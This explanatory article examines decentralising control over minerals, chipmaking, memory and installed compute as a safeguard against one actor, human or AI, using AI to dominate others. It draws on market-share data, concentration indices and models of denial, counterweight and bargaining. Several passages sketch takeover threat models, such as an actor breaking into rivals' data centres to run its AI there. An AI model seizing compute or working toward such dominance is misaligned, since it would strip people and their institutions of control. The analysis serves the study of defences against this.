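# Decentralising control over natural resources and compute as a safeguard against concentrated AI power

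## What it means to decentralise control over resources

Decentralising control over natural resources and compute is a proposed safeguard against concentrated AI power, in which one actor or a small group, human or AI, can use AI to impose its will on everyone else. Compute is the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models, and the processing power they supply. The argument is that AI depends on minerals, energy, land, water, chips and buildings, so an actor who cannot command enough of these cannot run enough AI to dominate, however good its software. If many independent holders each control part of the supply, a would-be ruler must first win over, buy out or defeat many of them.

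For most of history, rulers have depended on other people more than on any other input. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. That many people need to be persuaded, and they can refuse. If AI systems do the work instead, refusal loses most of its force, because a strike threatens no one when the strikers' labour has no value. An actor with a large AI workforce would still need electricity and chips, however, and supporters of the safeguard hope that spreading control over these resources would make that actor need other people's consent again.

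### From ore to a trained model

The compute supply chain begins with mined quartz. Refiners turn it into very pure silicon, grow the silicon into crystals and slice the crystals into thin discs called wafers. Miners and smelters also supply copper for wiring, gallium for some power electronics, and rare earths for the magnets in fans and disk drives. A fabrication plant, or fab, then builds the chip's circuits on the wafer layer by layer, using lithography machines that project each layer's pattern with light. The work takes months, and few plants can do it at the finest scale. Other plants cut the wafer into chips, package each AI chip with fast memory and mount the results in servers.

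Besides the servers it houses, a data centre needs land, a grid connection or its own generators, and a network fast enough for thousands of chips to work on one task. It also needs cooling, often with water, because the chips turn nearly all the power they use into heat.

Training comes last. The developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model, and after each batch the chips adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. After weeks or months, the developer has a file of weights that can be copied for almost nothing. Running the model, however, uses chips and electricity for every answer and every step of an AI agent's work. An actor who wanted the equivalent of a million tireless workers would need a great many chips running all the time. The safeguard therefore concerns the machines and the resources needed to make and run them, since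 a leaked model can spread in hours while a fab takes years to build.

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) treats infrastructure as the key constraint on AI. A region with a weak grid, too little water or poor connections faces real barriers to deploying AI, however capable its software is. It is less certain how tight this constraint is, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. There is also no agreed figure for how much compute domination would take.

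### Who owns it, who uses it, who can say no

People often confuse four facts about a resource: where it is, who owns it, who may use it and who can deny it to others. Suppose a drug company in Nairobi rents a thousand AI chips from an American cloud provider, which keeps them in a data centre in Ireland. The provider has ownership, meaning legal title. The drug company has access, meaning permission to use a resource that someone else controls and can take away. It lacks control, the practical ability to decide how people use a resource and to deny it to them. If the provider closes the account, the research stops immediately, and the company can only look for another provider.

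The provider does not have sole control either. The US government can forbid it to serve certain customers, and the site's electricity supplier can cut off its power, though neither owns the chips. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* cites export controls, sanctions and the concentration of platforms as evidence that outsiders' decisions can restrict access to compute.

Research on national AI policy has found the same gap between apparent and actual control. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026), summarising earlier studies, warns that a country can overestimate its autonomy if it judges by where its data is stored or by its written policy, because control depends on ownership, supply chains and where the machines are. The paper also describes a census of public cloud chips that sorts countries into a "Compute North" with enough to develop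 AI, a "Compute South" equipped mainly to run it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. The census is useful, but it records where chips are rather than who controls them, and a country in the Compute North may host machines that a foreign firm can switch off.

Control also comes in degrees. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes a range for states, from full domestic control to managed interdependence with foreign providers. A rough way to tell who has control is to ask who could refuse, and how long the refusal would hold.

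Decentralisation means dividing control among holders who can decide independently of one another. A company with thirty data centres in twelve countries is still one holder. Among policies that might distribute power over AI, 80,000 Hours lists sharing the best AI capabilities widely and building data centres in democracies outside the United States. Wide sharing may do a lot of good, but it doesn't divide control, because whoever shares can stop sharing. New data centres abroad divide control only if someone in the host country makes the decisions, rather than an American company that built them.

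Independence is the hardest part of the definition to meet. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), an essay defending the proposed US constitution, James Madison observed that if judges depended on the legislature for their pay, their independence in everything else would be "merely nominal". Ten data-centre owners may likewise be independent in name only if they all borrow from one bank or all rely on one firm's software updates.

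### Two ways to divide, two ways to count

Horizontal division splits control of the same input among several independent holders, such as ten owners of data centres. Each holder has too little to dominate, and a customer refused by one can go to another. Vertical division gives different holders control of different inputs that a user needs together, such as chip tools, chips and electricity. An actor could then own every data centre and still depend on whoever supplies the electricity. That supplier has blocking power, the ability to stop others from acting by withholding an input they need.

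Spreading control among more suppliers can reduce each one's power to block. Ten competing power companies each have hardly any blocking power over a data centre that can buy from all of them. If they merged, the new company would gain that power, and electricity would become a chokepoint, meaning an input with so few suppliers that one of them can hold up everyone who depends on it. A chokepoint in independent hands restrains a would-be ruler, but if he takes control of it, he can use it against others. How quickly blocking takes effect depends on the resource. A data centre stops at once without electricity, but one that can't get new chips can keep running its old ones for years.

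Two measures help assess horizontal division. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities use to assess mergers, is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all holders. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and *n* equal holders score 10,000/*n*. The minimum controlling coalition is the smallest number of holders who together control more than half of a resource. Adding up the holders' shares from the largest down until the total passes 50 per cent gives this number.

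If five holders have shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent, the HHI is 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250. The two largest holders have 55 per cent, so a majority coalition needs only two members. If ten holders have 10 per cent each, the HHI is 10 × 100 = 1,000 and a majority coalition needs six members, because five have exactly half. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal holders that would produce the same score, about 4.4 for the five unequal holders. The 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

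| Holders and shares | HHI | Minimum controlling coalition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One with 100% | 10,000 | 1 |
| One with 51%, forty-nine with 1% each | 2,650 | 1 |
| Four with 25% each | 2,500 | 3 |
| Five with 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% | 2,250 | 2 |
| Ten with 10% each | 1,000 | 6 |

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) doesn't show how many holders it takes to form a majority, so it is worth calculating both. If one holder has 51 per cent of a resource and forty-nine others have 1 per cent each, the HHI is nearly the same as for four equal holders. But the 51 per cent holder has a majority alone, while three of the four equal holders would have to combine to form one.

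Both figures depend on correctly identifying who controls each share. If one government can give orders to six of the ten equal owners, the HHI based on ownership is still 1,000 and the coalition is still six. Based on control, one actor has 60 per cent, the HHI is 3,600 + 400 = 4,000 and the coalition is one. Published ownership figures can easily miss this. Each measure also covers only one input at a time, so neither will show a chokepoint further up the supply chain. The 50 per cent threshold is also a convention, and an actor might dominate with less than half of the world's compute if the rest sat idle or the other holders could not work together.

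### Where the idea comes from, and who disagrees

Decentralising political power is an old idea. Madison described a republic that divides the people's power between federal and state governments, then divides each government's share among separate departments. He called this a "double security" for the people's rights.

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, applied the principle to machines in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He discussed a proposal for an automated engineering system made up of many independent programs that sell one another services. Because many people would write its parts and those parts would run on many machines, such a system could be "hard for any group to seize and abuse". Drexler expected people to have intelligent machines check and balance one another, much as constitutions have the parts of a government do.

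In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), written for the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit, Christine Peterson, Mark Miller and Allison Duettmann argued for combining decentralised AI with a wide distribution of resources. They favoured many AIs serving many different ends, with none able to dominate, over staking everything on one AI with the right goals. But they warned that an economy serves people who have something to offer in exchange, and if AI makes human skills worthless, people without capital will have nothing to offer. They therefore proposed giving everyone a share of the resources in space, which nobody owns yet.

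Peterson and colleagues wanted to keep ordinary people in the economy, and they avoided redistributing resources that already have owners because of the opposition it would provoke. Dividing control over existing mines, power stations and data centres, to keep the inputs to AI from a would-be ruler, goes much further. The 80,000 Hours proposal to build data centres in more democracies is closer to this, but it covers only new ones.

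The rival view is that dangerous technology is safest in few hands. *Engines of Creation* already contains part of this view. Drexler expected some "leading force" to be first with molecular assemblers, machines that would build things atom by atom. He thought that if the outcome of an arms race looked doubtful, this force would probably use its lead to keep opponents from catching up. He was confident in a workable defence partly because the defenders would then never face an enemy with half a continent's resources.

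80,000 Hours describes how concentrating power could reduce other risks from AI. A sole developer would have no competitors and so less reason to skimp on safety. If one country held all the power, there would be no great-power wars. And if only one actor had dangerous capabilities, fewer people could misuse them to make, say, a bioweapon. But 80,000 Hours responds that regulation, international coordination and technical work can reduce the same dangers, and that the struggle to become the sole power might make them worse. It considers the net effect of concentration on other AI risks unclear.

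Decentralisation also draws objections from people who want power divided but doubt that this is the way to do it. They argue that splitting up mines, grids and data centres wastes resources, because large units are often cheaper to build and run. They also argue that many holders find it harder than a few to agree on safety rules and keep to them, and that powerful actors tend to capture such arrangements, gaining effective control even though formal ownership is spread among many.

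## Who controls the inputs to AI today

Control of AI's inputs is much more concentrated at some layers of the supply chain than at others. One Dutch company makes every machine that can print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company earns three-quarters of the revenue from making chips that other firms design. More firms own the finished chips, although five American companies have most of them. The figures for each layer measure different things, such as tonnes, revenue or computing power, so equal shares of two layers wouldn't necessarily be equally useful to someone seeking power. Many of the figures are also estimates.

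### Minerals and lithography

China dominates the mineral inputs. The US Geological Survey estimates that in 2024 it mined about 70 per cent of the world's rare earths by weight and produced about 99 per cent of primary (newly produced, not recycled) gallium. China also refines roughly 90 per cent of the rare earths used in magnets. Estimates of its share of germanium, which is used in fibre-optic cable and some specialised chips, are usually around 60 per cent, but there is no reliable world total to check them against.

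These shares are for countries, and a country can contain many companies. For rare earths the distinction matters little, because the Chinese government sets production quotas and in 2024 gave them to only two state-backed groups.

Geology only partly explains why China dominates the supply of these minerals. Several continents have rare-earth deposits worth mining, but few countries have plants that can separate the elements. They are chemically so alike that separating them is slow and dirty work, which Chinese refiners have had decades to learn. Refineries extract gallium as a by-product when they process bauxite for aluminium, so most of it comes from China, which has the largest aluminium industry. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan used to produce gallium too, but stopped in the 2010s when prices were low. They could presumably start again, but that would take time, and until then China's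 export controls give it leverage.

In lithography, the main barrier to entry is know-how. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which chipmakers use for the finest circuits in mass production. Nikon and Canon of Japan compete with it only in older types of machine. An EUV machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin to make light of a wavelength that both air and glass absorb, so the light must travel through a vacuum and be directed by extremely smooth mirrors instead of lenses. ASML and its suppliers spent about two decades getting this to work well enough for a factory. ASML still doesn't have sole control of its product, because it relies on one German firm, Zeiss, for the mirrors and on the Dutch government for permission to export.

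### Chipmaking and memory

Most companies that design AI chips own no factories and pay a foundry, usually the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), to make their chips. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* puts TSMC at 75 per cent of foundry revenue in July to September 2026, followed by Samsung at 6.4 per cent and China's SMIC at 5 per cent. *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), from the rival research firm TrendForce, puts TSMC at 72.5 per cent for the previous quarter, within a point of Counterpoint's figure for that quarter.

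Both firms count chips of every generation, including cheap ones for household appliances, so TSMC's share of the advanced chips that AI needs is almost certainly higher. In *Foundry 2.0*, a forecast from the research company IDC, Zeng (2026) expected TSMC to have a much lower share in 2026, 44 per cent, of a wider market that includes companies making chips of their own design. The figure for the narrower market is the better guide to who can block an AI chip designer, since a factory that makes only its owner's chips is no use to other designers.

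A new leading-edge fab costs tens of billions of dollars, which rules out nearly every company. A fab also needs a good yield, the fraction of chips on each wafer that work, which engineers improve through long experience with a particular process. Samsung has the money and the fabs, but Counterpoint Research still considers the yield of Samsung's newest, 2-nanometre process the key to winning orders for advanced chips.

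According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre products to market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC. Intel's was Panther Lake, a laptop processor, and Samsung's was the Exynos 2600, a phone processor. Each company designed its chip for its own use. These products show that other firms can make such chips, but they haven't yet weakened TSMC's position with outside customers. TSMC's market share rose by four percentage points between the second quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, while Samsung's fell.

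Scarcity adds to TSMC's power because it can decide which customers get chips first, and those who have to wait have almost no other supplier. TrendForce found TSMC's 5-, 4- and 3-nanometre lines fully booked in the second quarter of 2026. Counterpoint Research reported that demand was exceeding supply for both advanced chips and advanced packaging, the step that joins an AI chip to its memory. TSMC also does much of this packaging. It is expanding, with a target of 125,000 packaged wafers a month according to Zeng, and has raised wafer prices by more than 5 per cent.

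The memory in that package is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of ordinary memory chips (DRAM) stacked so that data can move in and out quickly. Only three companies have a measurable share of the HBM market. Counterpoint Research (2026) puts SK Hynix's share of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 50 per cent, Samsung's at 33 per cent and that of the American company Micron at 18 per cent (figures are rounded). A year earlier SK Hynix had 64 per cent and Samsung 15 per cent.

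Samsung may since have taken the lead. The investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung's HBM revenue was $8.7 billion in the third quarter, against $7.6 billion for SK Hynix, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망* (Kwon, 2026), an article on the South Korean news site iNews24. Bernstein based the estimate on South Korean export statistics for the regions where each company has its plants. But its growth rates, 33 per cent for Samsung and 11 per cent for SK Hynix, imply that the two were almost level in the second quarter, at about $6.5 billion and $6.8 billion, when Counterpoint had SK Hynix far ahead. If Counterpoint's shares for that quarter and Bernstein's growth rates are both right, SK Hynix is still larger. Both sources nonetheless agree that the gap has narrowed sharply.

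Ordinary DRAM has a fourth sizeable supplier. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) gives Counterpoint's revenue shares for the third quarter as 38 per cent for Samsung, 29 for SK Hynix, 21 for Micron and 9 for China's ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). CXMT had 4 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. It doesn't appear in Counterpoint's HBM figures, and Counterpoint expects the company's share of the overall DRAM market to fall as the Korean companies ship more of the newest HBM.

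### Chip design

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips. Researchers compare designers' output in H100 equivalents rather than chips shipped, because a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. They divide a chip model's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, and multiply by the number of chips.

According to Voronoi's sponsored chart *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5 per cent of the total for five chip designers. Google followed with 976,000, then AMD with 226,000, Amazon with 221,000 and Huawei with 132,000.

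Google and Amazon designed those chips for their own data centres, though, so companies looking to buy chips had fewer options than the list suggests. Excluding those two, Nvidia's share was 89 per cent. Most of the rest came from AMD, since Huawei sells few AI chips outside China. Buyers may get a little more choice. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research institute estimates chip ownership, notes that Broadcom, Google's partner in chip production, plans to sell Google's chips to outside customers such as Anthropic.

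Software keeps many customers with Nvidia. Programmers have written AI code for its CUDA software since long before the current boom, and moving to another company's chips can mean rewriting and retuning that code. The *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026*, which an investment firm publishes through Air Street Press, counts mentions of AI chips in research papers. Mentions of AMD's chips rose from 251 in 2025 to 472 in 2026 and mentions of Huawei's Ascend 910 from 137 to 213, but Nvidia remained far ahead. These counts are indirect evidence, because companies needn't publish what they run. Google's success with its own chips suggests that lock-in is weaker for a company big enough to write its own software.

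### Who owns the installed compute

Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so ownership has to be estimated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the fullest account, covering the leading chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei up to the end of 2025. It estimates that five American operators of very large data centres, known as hyperscalers, own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute: Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle. Google alone has about 25 per cent, equivalent to some 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and chips it designed itself account for nearly 4 million of that total.

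Epoch AI derives these figures from chip companies' revenue and divides the chips among customers using analysts' estimates, company statements and capital spending. The evidence is thin in places. For 2024, the research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's then-current Hopper chips and Oracle 125,000, but Epoch found no other analyst's estimate for Oracle. Epoch has also published slightly different totals for the same five companies. One chart puts their share at 71 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, while its newsletter put it at about two-thirds, up from around 60 per cent. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reported Epoch's figure as more than 60 per cent. In all of these estimates, a few American companies hold a clear majority.

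The figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also have limits. They count chips as owned once the vendor delivers them, sometimes to a company that assembles servers, so some of those counted may not start running for weeks or months. They credit a technology company with some compute that it owns jointly with outside investors. They also place a sizeable minority of the world's compute in a category called "Other", which Epoch can't fully break down.

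Chinese companies together own just over 5 per cent, according to Epoch AI, less than any of the top American hyperscalers, and their share has been falling. That figure excludes compute that Chinese firms rent abroad and chips smuggled past US export controls. Epoch cites one estimate that smugglers got more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024, far short of the millions needed to close the gap. Huawei has become China's largest source of AI computing power, at least on paper, after tighter US rules interrupted Nvidia's official sales there.

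Epoch's ownership data don't cover how much compute is located in each country. An American company's data centre in Malaysia counts towards the American company. The Compute North and Compute South census described earlier records location, but only for public clouds. The owner's home country is probably a better guide than the site to who could refuse, since that country's government can usually give its companies orders wherever their machines are. The host government also has some power, since it can at least cut off the electricity.

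### Clouds and developers

Many users of AI compute rent it from a cloud provider. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took 67 per cent of what businesses worldwide spent on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, using Synergy Research Group data. Amazon is still the largest, but its share fell two points over the year while Google's rose two. These figures cover every kind of cloud computing, including ordinary storage and websites. Epoch AI judges that the same three companies are almost certainly the largest AI clouds too, but nobody seems to have good figures for that market alone.

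The companies that train the most capable models mostly rent their compute. OpenAI rents chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist provider CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and running their models. The estimates are 1.74 million H100 equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. The order near the top is uncertain because Google DeepMind's range, 1.0 to 2.5 million, overlaps with OpenAI's.

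Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15 per cent of the AI chips in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, and that those five developers together probably had less than half. Much of the remaining compute goes to other work, such as choosing advertisements and ranking posts for Google and Meta. Its owners could presumably switch some of it to frontier AI, so a developer's current use is a poor guide to how much compute its parent company could provide.

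### Concentration compared

The table below gives the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) and the minimum controlling coalition for each layer with usable data. Holders are countries in the mineral figures and companies in most of the others.

| Layer, and what the shares measure | Date | Largest holder | HHI | Minimum controlling coalition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare-earth mining, by weight and country | 2024 | China, about 70% | about 5,000 | 1 |
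| Primary gallium, by weight and country | 2024 | China, about 99% | over 9,500 | 1 |
| EUV lithography machines | 2026 | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 1 |
| Foundries, by revenue, all chip generations | Q3 2026 | TSMC, 75% | about 5,700 | 1 |
| High-bandwidth memory, by revenue | Q2 2026 | SK Hynix, 50% | about 3,900 | 1 or 2 |
| All DRAM, by revenue | Q3 2026 | Samsung, 38% | about 2,800 | 2 |
| AI chips shipped, by computing power and designer | Q4 2025 | Nvidia, 66% | about 4,800 | 1 |
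| Installed AI compute, by owner | Q4 2025 | Google, about 25% | about 1,150 to 1,700 | 3 |
| Installed AI compute, by owner's home country | Q4 2025 | United States, at least 71% | at least 5,000 | 1 |
| Cloud infrastructure, by customers' spending | Q2 2026 | Amazon | at least 1,500 | 2 or 3 |
| Compute used by five leading developers | Dec 2025 | OpenAI, 28% of the five | about 2,200 | 2 |

Some entries are ranges because individual shares are missing. Google has about 25 per cent of installed compute, and the other four hyperscalers have 46 per cent between them. The HHI would be about 1,150 if those four had equal shares, and close to 1,700 if one nearly matched Google and another held almost all the rest. The coalition is easier to determine. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle accounted for only 7 or 8 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2025, so Oracle probably owns no more than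 8 per cent of all AI compute. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon must then have at least 38 per cent between them, and the larger two of the three must have at least 25 per cent. Adding Google's share to that gives just over half.

In the cloud row, if the three firms split their combined 67 per cent equally, the HHI would be about 1,500, and any unequal split would raise it. The coalition needed for a majority in high-bandwidth memory depends on rounding, because SK Hynix would have a majority on its own with a true share of 50.1 per cent but not with 49.9 per cent.

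Installed compute appears to be the layer with the most widely divided ownership, and its concentration by company does not exceed 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the threshold for a highly concentrated market. But at least 71 per cent of it belongs to companies under US jurisdiction. Whether to count three holders or one depends on whether the US government could direct all of those companies at once, and whether they would obey.

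Some companies also operate in several layers, which is easy to miss when each layer is counted separately. Google is the second-largest designer of AI chips, the largest owner of compute, one of the three biggest cloud providers and probably the second-largest user of compute among frontier developers. It also rents chips to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Control is therefore less divided between layers than it may appear, at least from chip design onwards. Google still depends on outside manufacturers to make its chips, and this is the clearest check on it from another layer.

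### Which way the layers are moving

The foundry market has become more concentrated. On Counterpoint's figures, its Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) rose from about 5,200 in the second quarter of 2025 to about 5,700 in the third quarter of 2026, almost entirely because TSMC grew faster than its rivals. High-bandwidth memory became less concentrated, with its HHI falling from about 4,800 to 3,900 in the year to the second quarter of 2026. But the same three suppliers still make nearly all of it, so the more even split hasn't given customers a new supplier.

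The evidence that compute ownership is becoming more concentrated is mixed. The hyperscalers' share of all installed chips rose during 2024 and 2025, but Nvidia's other customers led its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026. The five hyperscalers accounted for slightly over half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that quarter, down from an estimated 55 to 60 per cent for most of the previous year, according to Epoch AI. One quarter is weak evidence of a trend, and Nvidia's sales don't include the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

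Planned capital spending gives some idea of who will own AI compute in the future. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, put the four companies' plans at 77 per cent above their 2025 total of $410 billion. Not all of this is for AI chips, since Amazon's budget also covers warehouses. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for the year, according to Epoch AI, and much of that will go to the companies that own the data centres it uses. Developers may use a growing share of the world's compute while the same few companies still own it. SpaceX even rents part of its capacity to its rivals Anthropic and Google.

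Nvidia is expanding beyond chips. The Next Web (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*, reported that Nvidia had agreed to acquire Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish and download open AI models. The purchase won't change the HHI for chip design, because Nvidia's share of that layer stays the same. But Nvidia would control an important source of models that run on any company's chips, and it could make models tuned for its own hardware easier to find. Its promise to keep the site open offers some protection, but users would have access at Nvidia's discretion.

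### Working alternatives

Some builders have tried to avoid the concentrated layers altogether. *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (October 2026), by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen of the Decentralization Research Center, surveys these efforts. It draws on 36 interviews with people who build or study such projects, three case studies by builders (OpenMined, the Ethereum Foundation and Civic AI), and a review of nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards. It finds that chip manufacture and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but that working alternatives exist everywhere else and don't need to match the most capable models to be useful.

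The first half of that finding agrees with the market figures for foundries. The second half is harder to assess, because a working system may serve very few people. Interviews with builders are a good way to learn what is possible, but not how much of the market the alternatives have won, and three companies still take two-thirds of spending on cloud infrastructure. A hospital that wants to run a modest model on its own machines may well be able to escape that concentration. Alternatives of this kind would help less in restraining the owner of a million frontier chips, because they don't try to compete at that scale.

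## How divided control stops one actor from dominating

Divided control could restrain the owner of a million frontier chips in three ways. Suppliers could refuse an input the owner needs (denial). Rivals could keep enough AI of their own to detect an attempt at domination, resist it and retaliate (counterweight). People who hold something the owner needs could demand payment and a say in decisions (bargaining). A division of resources that strengthens one mechanism can weaken another.

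### Denial

Suppose a company wants to triple its AI workforce so that it can overpower its government. It needs more chips and electricity, but the suppliers find out what it is planning and refuse to sell. The company then looks for substitutes, such as older chips or its own gas turbines, and draws on any stockpiles. If these run out before the suppliers give in, it must abandon the plan or take what it needs by force.

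Refusing to sell new chips does little against someone who already has enough. Cutting off electricity works faster, but the power station is usually in the same country as the data centre, where a ruler with an army can seize it. A foreign chip plant is harder to capture in working order, because it needs specialised engineers and regular deliveries of parts and chemicals from several countries. Withholding chips may therefore be harder to overcome than cutting off electricity, even though it takes longer to have an effect.

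### Counterweight

Rival companies and governments can act as a counterweight even if an attacker needs nothing from anyone. They use their own AI systems to look for signs of an attack, such as break-ins to military networks. If they find one, the same systems help people repair the networks, expose forged messages and plan a defence. The rivals can also threaten to retaliate, so that a would-be attacker expects to lose more than it could gain.

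How much compute rivals need to resist one actor depends on whether attack or defence is easier. In a simple model, the attacker has a share *s* of all compute and the defenders have a combined share *r*. If the defenders need *d* units of compute to match each unit of the attacker's, they hold out when *r* ≥ *d* × *s*. Against an attacker with 20 per cent, one equal rival is enough if *d* is 1. If *d* is 3, the defenders need 60 per cent, so three such rivals must resist together. If *d* is above 4, even the other 80 per cent of the world's compute is too little. Nobody knows the true value of *d*, which probably differs between hacking, propaganda and drone warfare.

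Shares of compute can also change during an attack. If an attacker with 20 per cent breaks into the data centres of two rivals with 20 per cent each, and runs its own AI there, it controls 60 per cent. Peterson and colleagues therefore treat secure computing as a precondition for any balance among AI systems. They thought that engineers had known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but that few companies would adopt a security mechanism that cost even 3 per cent more. Rented compute is also an unreliable counterweight, because its owner can cut off access. Anthropic, for example, could lose much of its compute in a dispute with Google or Amazon.

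Peterson and colleagues argue for releasing many AIs rather than trying to make a single powerful one safe by giving it the right goal. Anyone who hopes to do the latter must assume that people can constrain that AI. If they can, they could use the same ability to stop it from taking over, and release many AIs instead. The model is the US constitution, whose framers tried mainly to prevent tyranny rather than to design an ideal government. Checks and balances slow decisions, but Peterson and colleagues think the protection is worth the delay. Their argument shows that people who could control the first very powerful AI could also divide its power, but it gives them no reason to do so. Whoever gets there first may have the most to lose by sharing.

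Rivals with strong AI might also frighten one another into war. In discussing defences against nanotechnology weapons, Peterson and colleagues described a trap in which no side wants to fight, but each has a reason to strike first because it fears that another will. They saw no simple answer. Holders of AI could fall into the same trap, particularly if a surprise attack could disable most of a rival's data centres.

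### Bargaining

Workers have bargaining power because employers and rulers need them. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare a future AI economy to a state that lives off oil. A government with enough oil revenue needs little from its citizens, so it has less reason to educate them, keep them healthy or listen to them. Poor government and slow growth often follow, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine argue that if AI does most of the work and provides most of the tax revenue, powerful actors everywhere will lose the same reason to invest in people. They doubt that laws and institutions alone would protect people for long after that.

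Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and it has kept them. So the comparison is better evidence that a government's incentives would change than that every government would act on them.

Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, so that many people can acquire skills, savings and businesses while their work still has value. Later, when few people can compete with AI, ownership would have to replace work as their source of influence. The plan assumes that people will have enough time to do this. The research organisation METR had found that the length of task AI could complete doubled about every seven months. Extrapolating from METR's measurements, Drago and Laine expected AI to need almost seven years to complete month-long software tasks with 80 per cent reliability.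 *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) put the doubling time at about four months at the same reliability, which would shorten the seven years to about four.

In the economy that Peterson and colleagues imagine, growth is so fast that capital earns extraordinary returns, and even a modest holding could support its owner. But someone who owns a thousandth of a data centre may receive a dividend and still have no bargaining power, because they can't switch anything off. If a million households each sell a data centre electricity from their solar panels, the operator can easily do without any one of them. A cooperative that could withhold all their electricity at once could demand much more, including a say in what the data centre does. The households also need courts, or some other protection, to stop the operator or the government from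 taking the panels.

### Three monopolists or five equals

Whether control is divided vertically or horizontally determines which of these mechanisms is available. Suppose it is divided vertically, so that A makes all the chips, B supplies all the electricity and C owns all the land where anyone could put a data centre. This arrangement is very good at denial, because any of the three can block a project by refusing to take part. But it may provide no counterweight. Once the three have built a data centre together, whoever runs it may have the only powerful AI in the world, and the others must then rely on being able to cut it off.

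Now suppose that five actors each hold 20 per cent of the chips, the electricity and the land. Each can build AI systems alone at a fifth of the scale, and none can block the others from doing so. Four equal rivals balance each actor's power. But if one actor uses its share dangerously, the other four can stop it only by threats or force.

| Threat | A, B and C each monopolise one input | Five actors each hold 20% of every input |
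| --- | --- | --- |
| One holder builds in secret | It can't, because it needs the other two | It can, at a fifth of the scale |
| One holder cuts off another | All new building stops | The other carries on with its own fifth |
| One holder takes over a second | The third can still block it | It has 40%, against 60% for the rest |
| One holder takes over two others | It controls everything | It has 60%, against 40% for the rest |
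| One holder attacks with AI it already runs | The others can cut off its supplies but may have no AI | Four equal rivals can resist |
| All the holders conspire | No other holder can stop them | No other holder can stop them |

Three monopolists are more likely to block an actor that wants to dominate than five equal holders are. Suppose A is that actor, and each of the other holders independently has a 70 per cent chance of refusing to help. With three monopolists, A needs both of the others, so one refusal is enough to block it. The chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.3² = 91 per cent. With five equal holders, A needs two of the other four for a majority, so at least three must refuse. The chance of that is 4 × 0.7³ × 0.3 + 0.7⁴, or about 65 per cent, and A keeps its own fifth even if they do.

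These figures assume that the holders decide independently. If the same bribe or threat swayed them all, the chance of stopping A would be 70 per cent in both cases. The monopolists are therefore more likely to stop A only because they decide independently. However, B or C can block a harmless project just as easily as a dangerous one.

The AI chip supply chain combines concentrated production with divided ownership. New frontier chips depend on two near-monopolists, ASML and TSMC, while the chips already in data centres are spread more evenly among several owners. If one actor tried to outgrow everyone else, the chipmakers could refuse to supply it. If it attacked with the compute it already had, the other owners could use theirs to resist.

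### Why division would have to be deliberate

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in his essay *Balance of power* (December 2025) that the natural limits on large organisations are fading. Such organisations used to be hard to coordinate, and their know-how spread as employees left and competitors copied their products. Automation now lets a few people run a very large organisation, and a company can sell the use of its software without letting customers examine or change it. Since size also brings advantages that help the largest organisations grow further, Buterin wants governments and developers to spread technology deliberately, for instance by making products work with those of competitors.

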